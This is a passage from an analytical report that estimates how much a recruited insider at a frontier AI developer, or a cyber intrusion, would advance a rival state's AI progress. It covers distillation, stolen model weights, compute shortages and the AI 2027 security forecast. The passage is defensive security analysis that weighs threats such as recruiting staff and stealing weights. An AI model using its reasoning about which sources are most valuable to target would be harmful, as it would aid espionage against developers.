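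Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. However, the R1 paper they cite describes distillation from DeepSeek's own model, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek copied an American one.

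Distillation is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000 if each answer were 2,000 tokens long. The main risk is that the developer detects the accounts and closes them, a far milder consequence than a recruit or the recruit's sponsor may face.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the teacher's answers, but it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the teacher or which experiments failed. The sponsor also usually has to wait for a model's release before querying it. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current limits of AI may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

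Distillation is therefore most directly a substitute for stealing a released model's weights. A sponsor that can obtain part of the model's ability for less than a million dollars has less reason to risk an insider to get the full weights. Distillation reveals very little about unpublished methods or the next model, so an insider who can supply information on either should keep most of their value.

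### Why RAND's experts put people first

The specialists in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic insights. Technical controls cannot stop people from talking. An overheard conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an insight, whereas it would be only one step in a longer operation to steal weights.

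This ranking is weaker evidence about recruited insiders than it appears, because the study's main examples are employees who let something slip in casual conversation or at a conference. Two of the seven methods it lists under human intelligence, using former employees and coaxing information out of unwitting staff, do not require a current employee to cooperate knowingly. The ranking also covers insights, so it may not hold for weights.

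The ranking may also be out of date. The workshop took place in May 2025, and the AI Security Institute did not report a model completing its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026. The same specialists might rate hacking higher today, but their reason for ranking people first would still hold, because better hacking tools do not make conversations easier to protect.

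The specialists also thought that even the least capable attackers could use several of the 44 methods, such as deceiving employees or exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such methods succeed mainly because the defender's staff make mistakes or its procedures are weak. Many intrusions therefore also depend on people, even when nobody inside the company is disloyal.

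A real campaign would probably combine several methods, and recruits and intrusions complement each other. Hackers can collect documents that a recruit has no permission to open, and the recruit can explain what they mean. The recruit then has less need to open unfamiliar files, an activity that the company's monitoring should flag as unusual. A developer that investigates insiders and intrusions in separate departments might see only half of such an operation.

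A state can also use an intrusion to choose whom to recruit, since personnel records and private messages may reveal who is unhappy at work or short of money. US officials had a similar worry in 2015, after hackers whom they linked to China took the records of about 22 million people from the government's Office of Personnel Management. The salary details and Slack messages that Cathedral says it reached at Anthropic are more sensitive because they could be used in this way. A company that loses such records should consider which of its employees the thief might approach.

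A sponsor can also use each source to check the other. Suppose it is 60 per cent confident in an insider's tip and then finds a stolen document that agrees with it. If such a document would turn up 90 per cent of the time when the tip was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, the sponsor's confidence should rise to about 87 per cent (0.54 / 0.62). In the earlier example of a tip that could save three months or waste six, the sponsor needed to be more than two-thirds confident before acting. With the document, it could act without running its own test, unless the developer had planted both the tip and the document.

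## How much would one insider be worth, compared with a cyber intrusion?

On the assumptions below, a well-placed pre-training researcher would advance a strong sponsor by about three weeks in a year, and a single cyber intrusion by a little over a week. The intrusion could be worth more than the researcher if it had a good chance of reaching an unreleased model, or if the sponsor had no laboratory able to use what the researcher knew. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the ranking is more reliable than the estimates of time gained, but it also changes easily.

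### Converting an efficiency gain into time

Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms normally grows by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it has grown by *g*^*t*. An insight that multiplies efficiency by *m* at once gives the sponsor what it would otherwise have waited for until *g*^*t* = *m*. Solving for *t* gives

time gained = ln *m* / ln *g* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *m* is 1.5 and *g* is 3, the sponsor gains about 4.4 months.

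A value of 1.5 is plausible for a good researcher. The six new 10 per cent techniques in the earlier example would give a 1.8-fold gain if they multiplied in full, but they probably don't. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, and multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total. When they combined the improvements, the gain was 7.9-fold. Shrinking the 1.8-fold gain in the same proportion (on a logarithmic scale) leaves about 1.5.

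The threefold value of *g* is based on language models up to 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and found that progress shared by the whole field cut computing needs 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the rate at about sixfold a year among the most capable models and ninefold (range 3 to 40) among the most efficient ones. The same insight is worth 2.7 months at the sixfold rate and 2.2 months at the ninefold rate.

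A sponsor that is behind may care most about how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls about sixtyfold per year, though the figure depends on subjective weights. If that is right, an insight that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 saves only 1.2 months. The faster the field moves, the less time any one secret saves, because the sponsor would soon have made the same progress anyway.

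The pace may have risen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, threefold annual growth becomes ninefold (3²), which again gives 2.2 months.

These figures assume that the sponsor receives the insight, can use all of it and would not have found it for a long time. A more realistic estimate is

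expected gain = time gained × *u* × *n* × *d*

Here *u* is the share of the gain that the sponsor can use, which depends on its absorptive capacity; *n* is the chance that the sponsor would not soon have found the insight itself; and *d* is the chance that the source delivers before being exposed. At a 1 per cent monthly risk of exposure, *d* is about 90 per cent over a year.

### What a stolen model adds

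Stolen weights are a finished model, so the natural measure of their value is how far the sponsor lags behind the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag for models that anyone can download. For each one, it found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

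Those 93 days apply to almost any sponsor, because even a government with no AI laboratory can download Kimi. Stealing the best released model would therefore move a sponsor forward by about three months. The sponsor would gain less if it could already query that model or train its own model on the answers.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Participants in a discussion of *How far behind are open models?* matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro with some closed models released five months earlier and others released eight or nine months earlier. Lags also change quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but by early December the lag had grown by another 29 days because nothing had replaced it.

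An unreleased model would be worth more than a released one. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief who takes it the day it is finished gains those three months as well, or about six in all. Before the release, distillation isn't available as a cheaper substitute. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Chinese companies may have done so too, so the real gap between the best models on each side could be larger or smaller than 93 days.

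The advantage starts to shrink immediately, because the stolen file does not improve. If the sponsor's own models stay 93 days behind, they will match the stolen one after 93 days, and half the advantage will be gone after about 46. When the developer releases its next model, the sponsor is behind again unless it can repeat the theft.

### What changes when the sponsor is short of chips

China is the obvious sponsor to consider, and it is severely short of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could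 use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The national picture is similar to that of a single site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will produce for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

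Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips, some smuggled into the country and some rented abroad. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, that the US government and the American laboratories had moved that month to block smuggling, rentals abroad and distillation.

Efficiency gains are more valuable when compute is scarce. At Horinger, a 1.5-fold gain would be equivalent to adding 40,500 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, so adding that much capacity in hardware would cost about $3.2 billion. Epoch AI also projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. At that rate, a 1.5-fold increase would take about 11 months.

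The time formula can take account of this. If a sponsor's computing power also grows by a factor *c* each year, it makes overall progress faster, and

time gained = ln *m* / ln(*g* × *c*) years

If *g* is 3 and *c* is 5, roughly the growth seen at the frontier, an insight that gives a 1.5-fold gain saves 1.8 months. A sponsor that cannot add chips saves the full 4.4 months.

But some methods work less well on few chips, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique produces a 1.1-fold gain in a small run and a fourfold gain in one 100,000 times larger. A rival's best methods may therefore help a sponsor least when it is short of chips, which is when it most needs efficiency.

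Methods can also achieve only so much at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing used to train them. Methods mattered much more for small models. A well-informed sponsor without enough chips would probably build good cheap models but still fall behind at the frontier.

A shortage of chips limits the use of stolen weights more directly. Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so a sponsor with a fourteenth of a rival's chips can run roughly a fourteenth as many copies. That may be plenty for an intelligence service looking for software flaws, but it would not be enough to serve a whole economy or to run the large numbers of AI agents that the leading developers now use for research.

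### Three insiders and one intrusion

The next table compares three hypothetical insiders, each over one year, with a single intrusion. We assume the sponsor is a strong laboratory about three months behind the frontier, efficiency triples each year, and the sponsor's computing power grows fivefold each year. The full gains are calculated from the inputs described below, and the percentages are all assumptions. Results are in days because they are small.

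| Source | What it supplies | Full gain (calculated) | Usable share, *u* (assumed) | Not soon found anyway, *n* (assumed) | Chance of delivery, *d* (assumed) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training researcher | Methods, *m* = 1.5 | 55 days | 70% | 60% | 90% | **21 days** |
| Serving engineer | Methods, *m* = 1.2 | 25 days | 70% | 60% | 90% | 9 days |
| | Weights of a released model | 93 days | 50% | 70% | 5% | 2 days |
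| | *Both* | | | | | **11 days** |
| Senior manager | Research direction | 33 days | 50% | 100% | 90% | **15 days** |
| Intrusion | Weights of a released model | 93 days | 50% | 70% | 20% | 7 days |
| | Planning documents | 8 days | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 days |
| | *Both* | | | | | **9 days** |

The serving engineer works on running finished models for users. Serving methods save less than training methods, but the engineer has a small chance (5 per cent) of getting the weights out, assuming the developer requires two people to approve access and limits outgoing data.

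The manager's 33 days come from knowing a rival's failures, which could save a follower 18 per cent of its research computing under the assumptions used earlier. If research speeds up in proportion, it runs 1.22 times as fast (1/0.82), so a year of work covers an extra 2.6 months. That gain is only in algorithms, which supply about 41 per cent of overall progress in this estimate (ln 3 / ln 15), so it is worth 33 days of overall progress. The estimate already leaves out failures the sponsor would not have repeated, so *n* is 100 per cent. The usable share is only half because spare chips do not speed up research much when people or ideas are the bottleneck.

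The documents the intruders steal contain the same knowledge, but only up to the time of the theft, and are valued at a quarter of what the manager could supply in a year. The 20 per cent chance that the intruders reach the weights is the least certain number in the table, because there is no public case of outsiders taking a frontier model from a developer's own systems.

A rough check suggests that the estimate of 55 days for the researcher is not absurdly high. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a 93-day lag is about a twofold gap (15^0.25 ≈ 2). An insight that gave a 1.5-fold gain would close more than half of that gap. One researcher's knowledge could hardly be worth a tenfold gain to a sponsor this close behind, unless the developer had made a major discovery and not yet used it in a released model.

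### Which assumptions change the ranking?

| Change to the assumptions | Researcher | Engineer | Manager | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **21** | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Sponsor's computing power stays fixed | **51** | 27 | 36 | 21 |
| Exposure risk is 5% a month, not 1% | **12** | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Efficiency grows ninefold a year | 15 | 8 | **21** | 9 |
| Researcher knows only a 1.2-fold gain | 9 | 11 | **15** | 9 |
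| Stolen model is unreleased, worth six months | **21** | 14 | 15 | **21** |
| Same, and the intruders' chance of getting it is 50% | 21 | 14 | 15 | **49** |
| Sponsor can use only 10% of methods and direction | 3 | 3 | 3 | **7** |

*All gains are in days, with the highest in each row in bold.*

Freezing the sponsor's computing power makes everything worth more, because the sponsor would take longer to make progress by itself, but it doesn't change the ranking. A higher risk of exposure reduces the value of all three insiders, but the researcher still ranks first.

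How the insiders rank depends mainly on how fast the field is moving and how much the researcher knows. When efficiency grows ninefold a year, a fixed set of techniques saves less time, while a warning about a dead end saves as much research as before. Compartmentalisation has a similar effect. If it left the researcher with two new techniques to report instead of six, the gain would be about 1.2-fold, and the researcher would be worth less than the manager.

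Whether an intrusion is worth more than an insider depends mostly on whether the stolen weights are from a released model. To match the researcher's value, the intrusion in the table would need about a 57 per cent chance of getting the weights if the model has been released, and a 20 per cent chance if it hasn't. A longer lag also makes the intrusion worth more. Parekh's newsletter describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine, and at nine months the intrusion would be worth about 21 days even if the model had been released.

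The sponsor's ability matters just as much. A government that could use only a tenth of what it learned about methods would get more from an intrusion that stole a finished model than from an insider, because the model takes less skill to use.

The table also compares a year of an insider's work with only one attempted intrusion, but hackers can try again. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of getting the weights from 20 to 49 per cent, and the chance of getting useful documents from 50 to 88 per cent. The three attempts together would be worth about 19 days, nearly as much as the researcher. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a developer that notices one should be harder to break into the next time.

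A stolen model might also speed up the sponsor's own research, which the table leaves out. If research ran 20 per cent faster for the 93 days before the sponsor's own models caught up, that would add about a week. The effect could grow quickly as models take over more of the research, and would favour whoever was best placed to take the weights.

### The security forecast in *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to quantify this threat is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates most AI research during 2027. The forecast estimates how secure the leading American and Chinese developers would be at various dates and how many of their employees would be working for the other side. Like the later RAND study, it splits RAND's five security levels into one scale for weights and another for secrets.

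Dean's standard for protecting secrets shows how compact he expected them to be. A company meets a given level if it can stop the corresponding attacker from stealing a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes (about 1,700 words) of information from the past month. He wrote that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

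| Forecast | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China stays about six months behind the best internal US models until early 2027 | Best Chinese downloadable model is 93 days behind the best public US one; the gap between internal models is unknown |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one project around mid-2026 | No sign of it; Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November |
| AI speeds up AI research on the scenario's schedule | About five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right (Lifland and colleagues) |
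| 20 of 2,000 employees with privileged access at the leading US company are passing secrets to China by December 2026 | No proven case at any AI developer |
| China steals the best US model in early 2027 | Not yet due |

Dean's six-month lag is compatible with the 93 days, since the leading developers have models they have not released. It also agrees with the value given above to an unreleased model. The finding by Lifland and colleagues comes from the group, including Dean, that wrote *AI 2027*, so it is not an independent assessment of the forecast.

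His figure for spies is the hardest to test. He started from an infiltration rate of 0.5 per cent, roughly his estimate of the rate among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1 per cent for 2026. At the illustrative exposure rate used earlier, there is about a 12 per cent chance that 20 recruits would all stay hidden, so the lack of known cases so far is some evidence against his figure but does not rule it out.

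A poll that Dean cites points to a lower rate. Participants in a January 2025 workshop gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. That implies a chance of about 0.36 per cent for each researcher, or about 7 people in 2,000. A 1 per cent rate would put the chance of at least one among the 200 at 87 per cent. But the poll had only about ten participants, and it concerned researchers chosen through a government selection process meant to exclude spies.

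If Dean were right about the 20, any one of them would be worth much less than the insiders in the table. If each knew a random tenth of a company's important secrets, together they would know about 88 per cent of them (1 − 0.9^20). The twentieth would add only 1.4 per cent of the secrets, about a seventh of what the first supplied. The estimates above therefore apply to a sponsor's first source, and a developer that catches one spy among several may not reduce its losses much.

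### The case against putting a number on it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach but choose not to use one themselves. There are good reasons for this caution.

Nobody knows *g* well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that almost all the evidence points to rapid gains, several-fold a year or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The value of *m* for a particular secret is even less certain, and an outsider can only guess at it.

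The errors also multiply. Suppose the researcher's full gain is between 27 and 109 days, the usable share between 40 and 90 per cent, the chance that the sponsor would not soon have found the methods between 30 and 90 per cent, and the chance of delivery between 54 and 90 per cent. The expected gain could then be anywhere from 2 to 80 days, so 21 days is only a rough estimate.

The estimate would also be hard to check afterwards. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same company, the most efficient tenth turned computing power into performance at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. A stolen 1.5-fold gain would be too small to distinguish from that variation. An analyst who saw a Chinese model improve unexpectedly could not tell from its performance whether the company had stolen a method, found one itself or had a good training run.

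Months of progress may also be the wrong measure. A defence ministry might care more about learning that a rival's next model can break into the ministry's networks than about building such a model three weeks sooner. An average is also misleading because sources vary so much in value. Most East German technical sources supplied very little, so a typical recruit might be worth almost nothing, while a rare one might be worth several months of progress.

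These objections count heavily against using the 21 days to set a security budget, but less against the comparison between insiders and intrusions, because some of the uncertain inputs, such as how fast the sponsor's computing power grows, affect both. A developer deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on vetting staff or on isolating an unreleased model has to compare the two somehow, and it will be making assumptions whether or not it writes them down.
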